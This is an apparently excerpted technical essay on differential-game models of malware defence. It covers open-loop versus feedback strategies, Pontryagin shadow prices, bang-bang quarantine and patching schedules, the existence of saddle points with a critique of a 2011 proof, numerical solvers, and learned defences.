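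The alternative is to give the attacker a separate cost function. *Optimizing Active Cyber Defense* (Lu, Xu and Yi, 2016) does this for a contest in which the defender's own benign worms take computers back from the attacker's malware. In equilibrium, an attacker who is reluctant to reveal previously unknown exploits does not escalate the attack, and a defender who is reluctant to reveal advanced tools also holds back. Such restraint is plausible, but the phone game cannot represent it because the worm's author incurs no cost by killing phones. The defender now has to know the attacker's costs, though, and the equilibrium defence is only a best reply to the attack predicted from them. If the prediction is wrong, the defender has no guarantee of how well that defence will perform.

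### What the guarantee costs

The cap can be far above the damage that a real attacker would cause. In the quarantine table, the saddle-point defence limits the damage to 10. If the attacker is a thief who would never destroy anything, the damage is 9 with the long quarantine and 4 with the short one, so guarding against destruction adds 5.

Whether the long quarantine is worthwhile depends on how likely the destructive attack is. If its probability is x, the average damage is 9 + x with the long quarantine and 4 + 10x with the short one. These are equal at x = 5/9, so a defender who wants the lowest average damage should choose the long quarantine, which is the saddle-point defence, only if the probability of destruction is above about 56%. A defender who could not survive damage of 14 might still prefer the long quarantine at a much lower probability.

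In *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024) used simulation to measure a related loss, from a defender's pessimism about what the attacker knows rather than what it wants. A ransomware attacker tried to take over more than 80% of a 50-node network, while a defender scanned, hardened and restored machines. Both learned by trial and error over thousands of rounds. One defender trained against an attacker that could see only the machines it controlled and their neighbours, and another trained against an attacker that could see everything the defender saw.

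In 500 test rounds per setting, the defender trained against the all-seeing attacker did worse on average than the other defender. It spent 42% of its moves restoring machines, the most expensive action, while the other spent 33% and did more hardening. Galinkin and colleagues conclude that overestimating the attacker leads to costly overreaction.

Part of the gap probably comes from the learning method. The pessimistic defender learned to keep its losses small but stopped searching for ways to remove the attacker, and longer training made its results worse. An exact saddle-point solution has the lowest possible worst-case loss by definition, but a learning program has no such guarantee. The experiment is therefore better evidence about training automated defenders than about the saddle-point plan of a differential game. The overreaction does resemble the long quarantine in the table, though,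 because in both cases the defender incurs extra losses by guarding against a more dangerous attacker than the one it faces.

### Schedules, rules and announcements

The plans so far have been *open-loop strategies*, control paths that depend only on time, such as "refuse half of all calls for two hours, then accept them all." A *feedback strategy* is a rule that sets the effort according to the currently observed state, such as "refuse half of all calls whenever more than 5% of phones are infected."

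In *leader-follower* play, also called Stackelberg play, one side commits to a strategy and the other observes it before replying. Korzhyk and colleagues give a small game that is not zero-sum, in which the first number is the leader's reward and the second the follower's:

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both move at once, the leader plays a, which gives a higher payoff than b in either column. The follower then plays c, and the leader gets 1. If the leader can commit to b in advance, the follower's better reply is d, and the leader gets 2. If the leader instead commits to playing a and b with equal probability, the follower is indifferent between c and d, and the leader gets 2.5 on average if the follower chooses d. Los Angeles airport has used this kind of model to plan checkpoints and dog patrols,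 because attackers can watch the police before they act.

In a zero-sum game, the defender gets the upper value by leading and the lower value by following. If the game has a saddle point, these values are equal and the order makes no difference. This helps the phone network, because its schedule would be hard to keep secret. Khouzani and colleagues propose that the central unit compute when to stop quarantining and patching, and send those times to all devices in a single secure broadcast. Infected phones receive it too, so the worm may be able to read the schedule, but within the model this gives it no advantage.

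The main argument for open-loop play is that neither side can track the exact state of the network. Huang and Zhu make a similar point about human epidemics, where estimating the number of infected people takes large-scale testing and the results can arrive late. A schedule needs only an estimate of the state at the start. After the single broadcast, each phone can follow the schedule using only a clock.

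An open-loop defence guarantees the same upper bound on J even if the attacker watches the state. Once the defender's schedule is fixed, the equations determine the course of the epidemic for any attack, so the attacker can calculate at the start everything it would learn by watching. A reactive attack therefore produces some path v that the inequality J(u*, v) ≤ V already covers.

The objection to a schedule is that it does not adjust when the opponent makes a mistake or the model is wrong. Suppose the schedule has the phones refuse half of all calls for two hours, but a bug stops the worm after thirty minutes. The phones go on refusing calls for another hour and a half, which at the weights above adds 11.25 to the damage, more than an hour with every phone infected would add. The total stays below V but is much higher than it needed to be. If the worm instead spreads faster than the central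 unit estimated, the quarantine may end while the infection is still growing, and the damage may exceed V because V was calculated with the wrong b.

Huang and Zhu argue that an open-loop policy can be carried out as a feedback policy, because the equations give the state at every moment and each node can use that state to set its effort. But the node would react to a predicted state, not a measured one. If the worm died out by chance, the prediction would still show it spreading.

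True feedback needs observations, which can be misleading. Galinkin and colleagues cite surveys in which 20% to 32% of security alerts were false alarms. With 400 machines and a 1% chance of a false alarm per machine per hour, the defender would see about four alerts an hour with no attacker present. In their model, the defender estimates the probability of an intrusion from the number of alerts and acts once that probability passes a threshold. An attacker who knows the threshold can stay just below it and trigger the ransomware when the next move would risk crossing it. A feedback rule must therefore account for an opponent who tries to influence what the defender sees.

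Feedback strategies are also harder to compute. An open-loop solution describes one course of the game, from one starting point. A feedback rule needs the best action in every state that the network might reach, including those that only a mistake would lead to. Let V(t, S, I, D) be the damage still to come if both sides play their best from time t onwards, starting with those shares of susceptible, infected and dead phones. For the phone game it has to satisfy

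−∂V/∂t = min over r and p of the max over k of [c_I I + c_D D + c_P p + c_R (1 − r) + (∂V/∂S) dS/dt + (∂V/∂I) dI/dt + (∂V/∂D) dD/dt]

with V = C_D D at the end of the game. This is the Isaacs equation. The first four terms in the brackets are the cost per hour being paid now. The other three measure how the current choices change the future. For example, ∂V/∂I is the extra damage that follows from a slightly larger infected share, and dI/dt is how fast that share is growing. The players choose r, p and k to balance the present cost against the future one. The version with a single decision-maker is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, and Huang and Zhu give the difficulty of solving it as one reason for choosing open-loop policies.

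V is hard to compute because it depends on all the state variables at once. A computer can work backwards from the end of the game and store V on a grid of states. With 100 values for each of the three shares, the grid has up to a million points at every time step, which is manageable. With eight types of phone there are 24 state variables, and a grid with the same spacing would have 10^48 points. An open-loop solution follows a single path, so the number of equations grows only in proportion to the number of state variables.

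As a compromise, a defender can compute a new open-loop schedule every half hour from the latest estimate of the state. This catches large errors, such as defending against a worm that has died out, without solving the Isaacs equation. Each update needs a new estimate and another broadcast, and between updates the defence can't respond to changes in the state.

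## How a solution is computed, and when it is a true one

### What one infected node costs

Computing an open-loop schedule requires only the slopes of the future damage V along the single course the game takes. These slopes, called *shadow prices*, measure how much the damage still to come would change if slightly more nodes were susceptible, infected or dead. In the 1950s the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin and his colleagues found a way to calculate them without first solving for V.

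The method is easiest to follow with one state variable. Suppose a worm has infected 100 nodes of a network so large that it will not run short of victims. The number of infected nodes, x, changes at the rate

dx/dt = (v − 1.5u) x

where v is the attacker's effort at spreading the worm and u is the defender's effort at cleaning it up, both between 0 and 1. If both sides work at full effort, the infection shrinks by about 39% a day. If only the attacker does, it grows 2.7-fold a day. The game lasts ten days. Each infected node costs 1 a day, and cleaning at full effort costs 150 a day, so the damage is

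J = ∫ from 0 to 10 of (x + 150u) dt

In this version, spreading carries no penalty for the attacker, and more spreading always leads to more infected nodes later. The attacker therefore plays v = 1 throughout, and only the defender's plan remains to be computed.

Let λ be the shadow price of an infected node, meaning the damage that one extra infected node would add between now and day 10. Over a short time dt, the extra node costs dt and turns into 1 + (v − 1.5u) dt nodes, each worth whatever the price is by then. Setting the price now equal to that cost plus that later value gives

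dλ/dt = −1 − (v − 1.5u) λ

Costs after day 10 don't count, so the price λ is zero on that day. Its value at the start is unknown, so we calculate λ backward from day 10. If nobody cleans, λ is 1.7 on day 9 and 147 on day 5, because an infection present on day 5 has much longer to spread.

The *Hamiltonian* adds the present cost rate to the change in the state, valued at its price:

H = x + 150u + λ (v − 1.5u) x = x + (150 − 1.5λx) u + λx v

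Pontryagin's principle requires the defender to choose u to minimise H at every moment. In a game, the attacker must also choose v to maximise it. The coefficient of u in H is the defender's *switching function*. Full cleaning costs 150 a day and removes 1.5x nodes a day, each worth λ. If 1.5λx is more than 150, the switching function is negative and the defender should clean at full effort. If it is less, the defender should stop. Because H is linear in u, an intermediate effort is never better than both extremes, so the plan is *bang-bang*.

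Write z for λx, the value of all the infected nodes together. When the equations for x and λ are combined, the growth terms cancel and leave

dz/dt = −x, with z = 0 on day 10

So z is the number of infected node-days still to come, and the defender cleans at full effort while z is above 100. Since z can only fall, the defender stops once and never starts again.

By the stopping day s, x has fallen to 100e^(−s/2), and it grows freely afterwards. The infected node-days still to come are therefore 100e^(−s/2) (e^(10−s) − 1), and setting this equal to 100 gives s = 6.64. On average, only 3.6 infected nodes remain then. They multiply to about 104 by day 10, which the defender tolerates because this example has no penalty for nodes left infected at the end.

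| Defence plan | Infected node-days | Cost of cleaning | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full effort until day 6.64, then none | 293 | 996 | 1,289 |
| Best constant effort (0.85) | 340 | 1,275 | 1,615 |
| Full effort for all ten days | 199 | 1,500 | 1,699 |

### The prices in the phone game

The phone game has three state variables and therefore three prices, λ_S, λ_I and λ_D, for the susceptible, infected and dead shares. A recovered phone has a price of zero, because it costs nothing and cannot catch the worm again. In the notation used so far, the Hamiltonian of Khouzani and colleagues is

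H = c_I I + c_D D + c_P p + c_R (1 − r) + (λ_I − λ_S) b r I S − λ_S m p S − λ_I q m p I + (λ_D − λ_I) k I

Each term after the four running costs is a flow of phones multiplied by the resulting change in price. Infection changes a phone's price from λ_S to λ_I, killing changes it from λ_I to λ_D, and patching changes it to zero.

The prices obey

dλ_S/dt = −(λ_I − λ_S) b r I + λ_S m p

dλ_I/dt = −c_I − (λ_I − λ_S) b r S + λ_I q m p − (λ_D − λ_I) k

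dλ_D/dt = −c_D

and end at λ_S = 0, λ_I = 0 and λ_D = C_D. The last equation can be solved at sight: a dead phone costs c_D for every hour left, plus the terminal charge. The second has one term for each thing that can happen to an infected phone. It costs c_I an hour, it infects others, a patch may heal it, and the worm may kill it.

Collecting the terms that contain each control gives three rules:

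- The phones refuse as many calls as the minimum service allows while (λ_I − λ_S) b I S > c_R. In words, the network cuts message acceptance while the infections prevented are worth more than the traffic lost.
- The base stations send patches at full rate while λ_S m S + λ_I q m I > c_P, that is, while the phones immunised and healed are worth more than the bandwidth.
- The worm kills at its maximum rate while λ_D > λ_I, that is, while a dead phone will do more damage than a live infected one.

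With the earlier figures, the first rule is hard to satisfy. When 80 phones are infected, 320 are clean and b = 1.5, new infections occur at a rate of 0.24 of the network per hour. Refusing calls costs c_R = 15 per hour, so it is worthwhile only if λ_I exceeds λ_S by more than 62.5. On the same scale, a phone that stays infected for the full four hours and infects no others costs 40, and one killed in the first minute costs nearly 80. Quarantine is therefore worthwhile only if infected phones would go on to infect many more or die early. Late in the game it cannot be worthwhile, because λ_I and λ_S both fall to zero.

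Patching is far easier to justify. With m = 0.5, full patching immunises 0.4 of the network per hour, so even if it costs 1 per hour, a price of 2.5 on a clean phone is enough to justify it.

No term of the Hamiltonian H contains both a defence control and the attack control, so the network's best choice at any moment depends on the worm's plan only through the state and the costates. Khouzani and colleagues show that the costate for clean phones is always positive and the costate for infected phones is always higher, and they use this to prove their theorem on the timing of the defence.

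Putting the three rules into the equations for the states and prices leaves six differential equations. The values of the three states are known at the start, and those of the three prices at the end. No formula solves the equations, but the researchers report that computing a solution takes one second, and this time does not depend on the number of phones.

### A pair that meets every condition and still fails

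A saddle point in open-loop strategies must satisfy Pontryagin's conditions, but a pair of strategies that satisfies them is not necessarily a saddle point.

Go back to the one-variable game and make spreading costly. Say that full effort now costs the attacker 50 a day, perhaps because aggressive scanning exposes its servers. The game remains zero-sum if this cost counts against the attacker's score:

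J = ∫ from 0 to 10 of (x + 150u − 50v) dt

H = x + (150 − 1.5z) u + (z − 50) v

As before, z is the number of infected node-days to come, and the defender cleans while z is above 100. The attacker spreads the worm while z is above 50. Because z only falls, the defender stops before the attacker. Once both have stopped, the number of infected nodes stays constant.

If x_s is the number of infected nodes when the defender stops, the attacker goes on for another ln(1 + 50/x_s) days, and then neither player acts for the last 50/(x_s + 50) days. Both periods get longer if the defender stops later, so only one stopping day makes the game last exactly ten days. The defender stops on day 6.46 and the attacker on day 9.07. A pair of plans in which the defender never cleans can be ruled out, because at least 1,000 infected node-days would then lie ahead at the start.

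With these plans there are 292 infected node-days, and the attacker spends 454, which gives −162 before the cost of cleaning. Now keep the defender's plan and let the attacker do nothing for ten days. The infection dies away after 67 infected node-days, and the attacker spends nothing, so the score is 67. The cost of cleaning, 969, is the same in both cases. The attacker therefore gains about 228 by never attacking. (It does slightly better still, at 71, by spreading for the first fourteen hours only.)

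The conditions don't detect this because they test one moment at a time, with the rest of the plan held fixed. An extra hour of spreading on day 9 looks worthwhile because earlier spreading has built up the infection. But the whole attack after day 6.46 costs 131 and produces 100 infected node-days, 14 of which would have occurred anyway.

Every open-loop saddle point must meet the conditions. Only one pair of strategies does, and it is not a saddle point, so this game has no open-loop saddle point. Instead, each player would keep changing plans in response to the other. A defender who expected an idle attacker would stop cleaning on day 1.4. An attacker who expected that would spread the infection for ten days and cause more than 250,000 infected node-days, and the defender would then return to a long clean-up.

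### What the 2011 proof establishes

If a saddle point is known to exist and only one pair of plans meets the conditions, that pair must be the saddle point. Khouzani and colleagues state in the conference version of their paper that both players' controls depend on time alone, and leave the proof of existence to the longer version. There, a single paragraph cites a theorem on page 91 of *Differential Games and Related Topics*, edited by Harold Kuhn and Giorgio Szegő (1971), and checks its requirements. The rates of change must be continuous and bounded, the costs must be continuous, and both must be linear in the controls. The controls must range over convex sets, which contain every mixture of their members, as the interval from 0 to 1 does.

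The game with the costly attack meets all of these conditions. Its rate of change, (v − 1.5u)x, is continuous and linear in u and v, and so is its cost rate. The controls lie between 0 and 1. Even an unopposed worm reaches only 2.2 million nodes in ten days, so the rate is bounded over every state the game can reach. Yet the game has no open-loop saddle point, so these conditions alone cannot guarantee one. The theorem must either concern another kind of strategy or have a further condition that the 2011 proof does not check.

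The first is much more likely. The bookseller AbeBooks lists the volume's contents, which open with lectures by Leonard Berkovitz, Austin Blaquière and Avner Friedman, and page 91 probably falls in Friedman's. *Differential Games with No Information* (Wilson, 1971), a doctoral thesis from the same year, names Friedman among the mathematicians who divide the game into short time intervals. Each player holds a control constant within an interval and can respond to what has happened when the next one begins. Such a player reacts during the game, whereas the phones in the 2011 model follow a timetable.

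The reason for slicing time is that a rule that reacts instantly may not define any course of the game. Suppose the defender in the one-variable game cleans at full effort when more than ten nodes are infected and does nothing otherwise, while the attacker spreads at full effort. At ten infected nodes the defender is idle and the number rises, but at any number above ten it falls. Staying at exactly ten would take an effort of two thirds, which the rule does not allow, so the differential equation has no solution from that point on. Wilson finds the same problem in one of Isaacs's games, about a driver chasing a pedestrian, when the driver can react instantly.

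With short intervals, the order of play within each one could matter, since one side might see the other's choice first. It stops mattering as the intervals shrink if

min over u of the max over v of H = max over v of the min over u of H

in every state and at every price. This is the *Isaacs condition*. It holds in the phone game and in the costly-attack game, because H splits into separate terms for the two sides. It fails in the two-office game of the previous section if the players can move the repair team and the attack at any moment, because there the side that moves second always wins the exchange. Buckdahn, Li and Quincampoix (2012), in *Value Function of Differential Games without Isaacs Conditions*, show that such a game still has a value if the players choose at random in each interval.

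A game can have a value without having a saddle point, because the upper and lower values can agree without any pair of strategies achieving them, as Rockafellar points out in another chapter of the 1971 volume. Friedman (1974), in *Differential Games*, covers the existence of values and of saddle points in separate chapters. Berkovitz proved that a broad class of pursuit games has a value when the Isaacs condition holds, and Qian, in *Topics in differential games*, later proved that those games also have saddle points. All these results depend on which strategies the players may use, so the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Differential games* specifies the class of strategies before it describes what a player can achieve.

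In the costly-attack game, it matters whether the defender can react to the number of infections. If the attacker stayed idle, fewer than one infected node would remain, on average, shortly after day 3. A defender who could see this would stop cleaning instead of paying for the three more days that the timetable requires. The attacker gains from staying idle largely because a defender who cannot see the infections wastes money.

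Wilson gives a different condition for games played blind. An open-loop saddle point exists if the players' sets of plans are bounded, closed and convex, and if J varies continuously with the plans, is convex in the defender's whole control path and is concave in the attacker's. J is convex in the defender's path if averaging two of the defender's plans never gives a higher J than the average of their results, and concave in the attacker's if averaging two of the attacker's plans never gives a lower J than the average of theirs. Fichefet had stated some of these results in 1968, but Wilson found serious errors in the proofs.

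J should be concave in the attacker's path, but linearity at each moment does not ensure this, because the effects of spreading compound over time. If the defender does nothing, ten days of full spreading produce about 2.2 million infected node-days, ten days at half effort produce about 29,000, and no spreading produces 1,000. The half-effort figure is less than 3% of the average of the other two, so J is convex instead. Spreading therefore has increasing returns, and the attacker's best plan can jump from almost no effort to nearly full effort after a small change in the defence.

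In the first version of the game, 1,289 is a true saddle-point value despite the same compounding, because the attacker has one plan that is best against every defence and J is convex in the defender's plan.

In the phone game, the attacker chooses how fast to kill phones. If the worm did not spread, the damage would be convex in the patching path. It would also be concave in the killing path as long as a dead phone adds at least as much damage per hour as an infected one, as it does in the paper's examples. A saddle point would then exist. When the worm does spread, infections multiply as they do in the one-variable game, and this argument fails. The 2011 proof therefore leaves open whether the phone game has an open-loop saddle point, and the costly-attack game doesn't show that it lacks one.

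The defender's plan caps the damage at V, whatever the attacker does, if the computed pair is a saddle point. That has to be checked for each set of weights and rates. The 2011 paper's theorem about the shape of the defence is less secure than it appears, but a conditional version still holds, in which any open-loop saddle point that exists must have that shape. Many results on these games are conditional in this way. Wilson's thesis separates its necessary condition from its existence theorems and from a procedure for deciding whether a given game in one class has a solution. A paper that claims only to have found paths satisfying the necessary conditions makes a weaker claim than the 2011 paper and doesn't need an existence theorem to support it. To call those paths optimal, it would need an existence theorem or a direct check.

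According to Wilson's thesis, a true open-loop saddle point remains a saddle point even if both players, and not just the attacker, can observe the state, fully or in part.

### Solving the equations

The equations are hard to solve because the states are known at the start and the costates at the end. The usual method is *forward–backward iteration*, which starts with a guess at both control paths, runs the state equations forward to the horizon, and then runs the costate equations backward along the resulting states. The switching rules then give new control paths, and the process repeats until the paths stop changing.

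The iteration may never converge. In the one-variable game with a free attack, each round multiplies the error by about 41 near the solution. Starting from a guess that the defender stops on day 6.60, close to the correct 6.64, the next rounds give days 7.65, 1.74 and 10, and the iteration then alternates between days 1.36 and 10 forever. If the defender is assumed to stop early, the infection grows rapidly, the prices rise sharply, and under the rules the defender should clean to the end. If the defender is assumed to clean to the end, few infected node-days lie ahead, and under the rules the defender should stop almost at once.

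The remedy is to move only part of the way towards the new answer in each round. Here the stopping day settles only if each step covers less than about 5% of the distance, so the calculation takes many more rounds. Another method, *shooting*, guesses the starting costates, runs all the equations forward and adjusts the guess until the final costates come out right. It is just as sensitive, since an error of 1 in the starting value of z grows to about 43 by day 10. When the only unknown is a single stopping day, it can be found by repeated halving. That search doesn't work for a model with eight types of phone, which has 24 states and 24 costates.

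A solver's failure to converge does not show that the game has no solution, since the free-attack game has one. Convergence does not show that the answer is a saddle point, either. In the costly-attack game, a well-damped solver that converged could reach only days 6.46 and 9.07, because no other plans satisfy the equations.

We can test a computed pair of plans by fixing the defender's plan and searching for the best attack against it, then fixing the attacker's plan and searching for the best defence. Each search involves only one decision-maker. In the free-attack game both searches give 1,289, so the pair is a saddle point. In the costly-attack game, the best attack on the computed defence scores 1,040, and the best defence against the computed attack gives 807. The upper value of the game is therefore at most 1,040 and the lower value at least 807. A defender who took 807 as the most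 an attacker could score against the computed defence would underestimate it by 233.

The score is net of the attacker's costs, so in this example the attacker does better by harming the network less. The network's loss is 1,261 if the attacker follows the computed plan and 1,036 if the attacker stays idle, but staying idle saves the attacker more in costs than it gives up in damage.

The search for the best attack must start from several very different plans. If it started only near day 9.07, it would end there, because stopping the attack slightly earlier or later scores worse. It finds the better plan only if it also tries short attacks. Neither version of the 2011 paper reports such a check or a proof that the six equations have only one solution. At one second per solution, a few hundred such checks would take minutes.

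For small models, solving for V on a grid avoids the issue. Kushner (2005) describes methods that replace the continuous system with a random walk between grid points. They converge under broad conditions, and an extension covers zero-sum games with random noise. Like other grid methods, they are practical only with few state variables.

### Learning the defence by trial and error

Recent papers on larger networks use machine learning for the last step. *Joint Differential Game and Double Deep Q-Networks for Suppressing Malware Spread* (2023) deals with smart factory devices that have little computing power. It models malware and patches as two processes spreading on separate layers and sets up a differential game between them. It uses optimisation theory to derive control strategies for both, then adds a learning algorithm, DDQN-PV, to suppress the malware in its experiments.

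A deep Q-network is a neural network that estimates, for each state and each available action, the total reward that will follow. It learns by playing a simulation repeatedly and comparing each estimate with what happens next. Because it picks the action with the highest estimate, it tends to favour actions it has overrated by chance. The "double" version reduces this bias by using one network to pick the action and a second to estimate its reward.

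Yizhou Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Malware Patching Strategies in Edge Intelligence IoT Systems*, take the same approach to a game between infected household or industrial devices and the *edge nodes*, the nearby computers that serve them. They derive the best patching strategies from optimal control theory, then use a spiking network, in which artificial neurons exchange brief pulses rather than continuous numbers, to make decisions in practice. In their simulations, edge nodes using the spiking network contained the malware better than those using a double deep Q-network or a refinement of one.

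Such a learner replaces the grid. Its estimates approximate V in the states it has visited, so it produces a feedback rule without the shadow prices or the backward run. It can also work with a simulator whose equations nobody has written down. Choosing from a short list of actions loses little in games like these, where the best effort is usually the highest or the lowest. In the free-attack game, a defender who could change effort only once a day would stop on day 7 and suffer damage of 1,302, about 1% more than the minimum.

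Pontryagin's conditions give a test that any open-loop solution must pass, and the grid method has a proof of convergence, but a deep Q-network generally has no such test or proof. The method also assumes that its environment behaves in a stable way, which is false when the attacker adapts to the defender. If the attacker keeps to a fixed pattern during training, the network learns at best a good reply to that pattern and may do badly against another attack, just as an optimal-control schedule can.

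Comparing two learners shows which did better against the simulated attacks, but not the most damage a different attack could do or how far the better learner is from the best possible defence. Small games with known solutions could be used to measure that distance. A learner trained on the free-attack game should come close to 1,289, and its defence in the costly-attack game should be tested against both an idle and a persistent attacker.

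## When to defend and how hard

### Full effort, then nothing

Khouzani and colleagues use the switching rules of the phone game to work out when to defend. At a saddle point, the base stations send patches at full rate until a threshold time and then stop permanently. The phones accept as few calls as the minimum service allows until their own threshold time, then accept every call. This holds for any open-loop saddle point that exists, provided that infected phones do some damage every hour and the patch works no better on infected phones than on clean ones (q is at most 1).

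The thresholds divide the game into phases. Both defences run in the "aggressive" phase, one of them continues through the "watchful" phase, and neither runs in the "relaxed" phase. If the cost of a defence is high enough, its threshold is zero and the network never uses it.

The weights determine which defence ends first, and with the figures used earlier (b = 1.5, m = 0.5, q = 0.5, c_R = 15 and c_P at most 1), it must be quarantine. Refusing calls is worthwhile only while (λ_I − λ_S) b I S is above 15, and since S is below 1, λ_I I must then be above 10. Healing infected phones alone is therefore worth more than 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5 an hour, which exceeds c_P, so patching is worthwhile whenever quarantine is.

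The proof follows two quantities through the game: the value of a full quarantine, Q = (λ_I − λ_S) b I S, and the value of full patching, P = λ_S m S + λ_I q m I. Combining the equations for the states and the prices gives

dQ/dt = −b I S [c_I + (λ_D − λ_S) k + (λ_I − q λ_S) m p]

dP/dt = −m I [(λ_I − q λ_S) b r S + q (c_I + λ_D k)]

Every term in the brackets is nonnegative. An infected phone always has a higher costate than a clean one, and q is at most 1. The worm kills phones only when a dead phone's costate is at least that of an infected one, so the term with λ_D − λ_S is also nonnegative. Q and P therefore fall throughout the game. Both reach zero at the horizon, where the costates of clean and infected phones are zero, so each can cross its cost only once, from above.

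The argument depends on the price of an infected phone staying above that of a clean one, which Khouzani and colleagues prove by working backward from the horizon. Both prices are zero at the end, but just before it the infected phone has the higher price because it still costs c_I an hour. Suppose the prices were also equal at some earlier moment, and take the last such moment. The gap between them must then be positive from that moment until the end. But the equations show that the gap would be shrinking at that moment, so it would be negative immediately afterwards, which is a contradiction.

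Optimal effort therefore never rises, even while the infection is growing and a security team's instinct would be to escalate. In the one-variable example of the previous section, the defender stops cleaning on day 6.64 and then does nothing while the infection multiplies 29-fold. The best effort in that example depends on the number of infected node-days still to come, which falls every day as the end of the game approaches.

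### What timing is worth

The alternative is a constant defence, with one patching rate and one acceptance rate for the whole game. Khouzani and colleagues compared the constant defence that had the lowest worst-case damage with the saddle-point defence, for outbreaks that start with 10% to 60% of phones infected. They describe the gain from timing as a "220% to 270% reduction", which is impossible because a 100% reduction would leave no damage.

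The figures may mean that the best constant defence suffers 2.2 to 2.7 times as much damage as the timed one, in which case timing removes 55% to 63% of the damage. If they mean 220% to 270% *more* damage, timing removes 69% to 73%.

Their figure plots the comparison for a patch that heals infected phones perfectly (q = 1) and for one that only immunises clean phones (q = 0). With q = 0, neither reading can hold across the whole range. Let M be the damage if every phone were infected at the start and the worm killed phones as fast as it could. Constant zero defence suffers at most M, because a phone infected later does less damage and a dead phone does more than a live infected one. The timed defence can't heal the phones infected at the start. If these make up 60% of the network, a worm that kills at full speed causes at least 0.6M, so timing can reduce the damage by at most 40%. The ceiling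 is 50% if half the phones start infected, and 90% if a tenth do. The quoted range can only describe the healing patch or the smaller outbreaks.

A large gain is plausible where this ceiling doesn't bind. These weights penalise quarantine so heavily that a constant defence can hardly use it, whereas a timed defence can use it for an hour when it matters most. The comparison assumes that the computed pair of plans is a true saddle point.

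Timing helps less in the one-variable example, where it cuts the damage by 20% compared with the best constant effort. *Differential Game-Based Strategies for Preventing Malware Propagation in Wireless Sensor Networks* also finds bang-bang strategies for both sides, but its abstract claims only that they reduce the overall cost "to a certain extent".

### Waiting for a patch

The timetable starts when the network knows about the worm and has a patch ready, but real defenders lose time before that. Suppose the defender in the one-variable example can start cleaning only after one day. By then the 100 infected nodes have become 272, and the best plan is to clean until day 7.60. Damage rises from 1,289 to 1,786. After a two-day delay it is 3,134. The cleaning cost falls slightly, from 996 to 975, so all the extra damage comes from infected nodes.

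Ghosh and Kumar (2026), in *Internet malware propagation*, similarly found that the number of infections an intervention prevented fell exponentially with the delay in starting it. Their model included a latent stage and fading immunity, and they fitted it to infection counts from a dataset of Windows malware.

In the phone game, the phones should start the quarantine immediately, even if no patch exists yet, and relax it at a single threshold. The formula for dQ/dt holds for any patching path, including one that is zero for the first two hours. Q still falls from the start, so if refusing calls is ever worthwhile, it is worthwhile immediately.

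Another model leads to a different answer. In *Optimal Quarantining of Wireless Malware Through Reception Gain Control*, Khouzani and colleagues let each infected node receive its patch after a random delay, while clean nodes stay vulnerable. The defender controls only the range over which devices communicate. They prove that when the cost of a shorter range is concave, the best range can switch abruptly up to twice between its lowest and highest values. Their equations show why. With δ for the rate at which infected nodes recover, the value of quarantine changes at the rate

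dQ/dt = b I S (δ λ_S − c_I)

This is positive when λ_S is greater than c_I/δ, the damage one infected node does by itself before it recovers. λ_S can be this large because a clean node may become infected and pass the infection on. In Kermack and McKendrick's example, 50 people above the epidemic threshold led to about 100 cases, so each susceptible person above the threshold added about two cases. While λ_S is above c_I/δ, quarantine becomes more valuable over time, and the best plan may be to leave communication alone at first, restrict it once many nodes are infected, and then relax the restrictions.

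The two models differ in what the network gains from delaying the infection. In the phone game, each hour of quarantine gives the base stations another hour to immunise clean phones. Without immunisation, an early quarantine mostly postpones the same outbreak.

### After the horizon

Because costs stop on day 10 in the one-variable example, the defender lets the infection end at about 104 nodes, above the 100 it started with. The defender stops defending when 100 infected node-days remain. The unopposed infection then grows by one node per infected node per day, so it finishes 100 nodes above its level on the stopping day, however long the game is.

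| Horizon | Cleaning stops | Infected at the stop | Infected at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | day 3.2 | 20 | 120 |
| 10 days | day 6.6 | 3.6 | 104 |
| 20 days | day 13.3 | 0.13 | 100 |

In the twenty-day game, the rebound is mostly an artefact of the equations. An average of 0.13 infected nodes means the chance that any node is still infected is at most 13%, so the worm has probably died out. In the ten-day game, several nodes are likely to still be infected, so the rebound is real.

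An operator who planned ten days at a time would let the infection recover near the end of each plan. Two consecutive ten-day plans lead to total damage of about 2,590. A single twenty-day plan leads to about 2,300, because the defender does not let the infection recover in the middle.

Adding a terminal cost corrects this without lengthening the game. If each node still infected on day 10 adds 10 to the damage, the value of the infected nodes, z, ends at 10 times their number instead of at zero. The defender still cleans while z is above 100, which now lasts until about day 8.25, and about 9 infected nodes remain at the end. Damage, including the terminal cost, is 1,535, compared with 2,325 for the old plan under the same rules. If the terminal cost is 148 or more per node, the defender never stops cleaning.

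The charge should equal the damage that an infected node will do after the game ends, which the operator has to estimate. The phone game leaves the charge out, which amounts to assuming that this damage is zero.

Adding a terminal charge for infected phones would not change the shape of the defence in the phone game. The formulas for dQ/dt and dP/dt stay the same, and an infected phone still has a higher price than a clean one, so Q and P still fall throughout. But they no longer have to end at zero. If the charge is large, one or both may still be above their cost at the horizon, and the corresponding defence then continues until the end.

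### How hard: the shape of the cost

So far the best effort has always been all or nothing, because cost rises in proportion to effort. Suppose instead that cleaning costs 150u² a day. Full effort costs the same as before, but half effort now costs only a quarter as much. This suits a team that starts with the machines that are easiest to reach. The Hamiltonian becomes

H = x + 150u² + z (v − 1.5u)

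and the effort that minimises it is z/200, or 1 if z is above 200. The defender works at full effort only until day 2.23. Effort then falls gradually, reaches one half on day 7.4 and comes to zero on day 10. The infection is smallest, at 16 nodes, on day 5.5 and grows to 83 by the end, again while the defender is easing off.

| Plan when cleaning costs 150u² | Infected node-days | Cost of cleaning | Damage |
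|---|---|---|---|
| Full effort until day 2.23, then falling | 335 | 804 | 1,139 |
| Full effort until day 6.64, then none | 293 | 996 | 1,289 |
| Best constant effort (0.79) | 456 | 936 | 1,392 |

The all-or-nothing plan scores the same with the quadratic cost as it did with the linear cost, since u² equals u when u is 0 or 1. Using it here wastes 150, or about 12% of the damage.

In *Dispatch then Stop*, Khouzani, Sarkar and Altman prove the general result for patching against a worm whose behaviour is fixed. If the cost of bandwidth is concave (each extra unit costs no more than the one before), the best plan is to patch at the maximum rate and then stop abruptly. If the cost is strictly convex (each extra unit costs more than the one before), the best plan is to start at the maximum rate and reduce it continuously. The same holds when patched nodes pass the patch on, but the abrupt stop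 should then come earlier because many more nodes are handing out patches. Eshghi and colleagues extend the result to networks with several types of node, each with its own stopping time.

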